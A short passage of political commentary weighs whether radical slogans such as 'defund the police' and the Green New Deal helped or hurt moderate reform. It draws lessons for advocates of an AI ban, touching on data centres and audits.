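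The slogan "defund the police" may have done less harm than it appears. Murders rose by almost 30% in 2020, which could explain much of the new enthusiasm for police spending. The Senate negotiators had also been stuck on other questions, including when people could sue individual officers. More than 30 states passed laws on police oversight or the use of force within a year of Floyd's death, so the slogan didn't make modest reform impossible, though the video of the killing and the enormous protests probably explain those laws better than the slogan does.

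On balance, the Green New Deal probably hurt climate reform in Congress, where Republicans could block bills and needed a reason to, and did less harm in the states. The record on AI so far is similar. The main difference is that an AI ban polls well on its own, so moderates risk less by being associated with it. But the Green New Deal was just as popular at first, so its later history is a relevant warning for advocates of a ban.

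President Biden told Congress in 2022 that "the answer is not to defund the police" and asked for more police funding. He also tightened the rules for federal officers that May, but the radical demand had mostly helped him look moderate while moving away from what the activists wanted. A senator who condemns an AI ban could likewise look moderate while supporting more data centres instead of audits.
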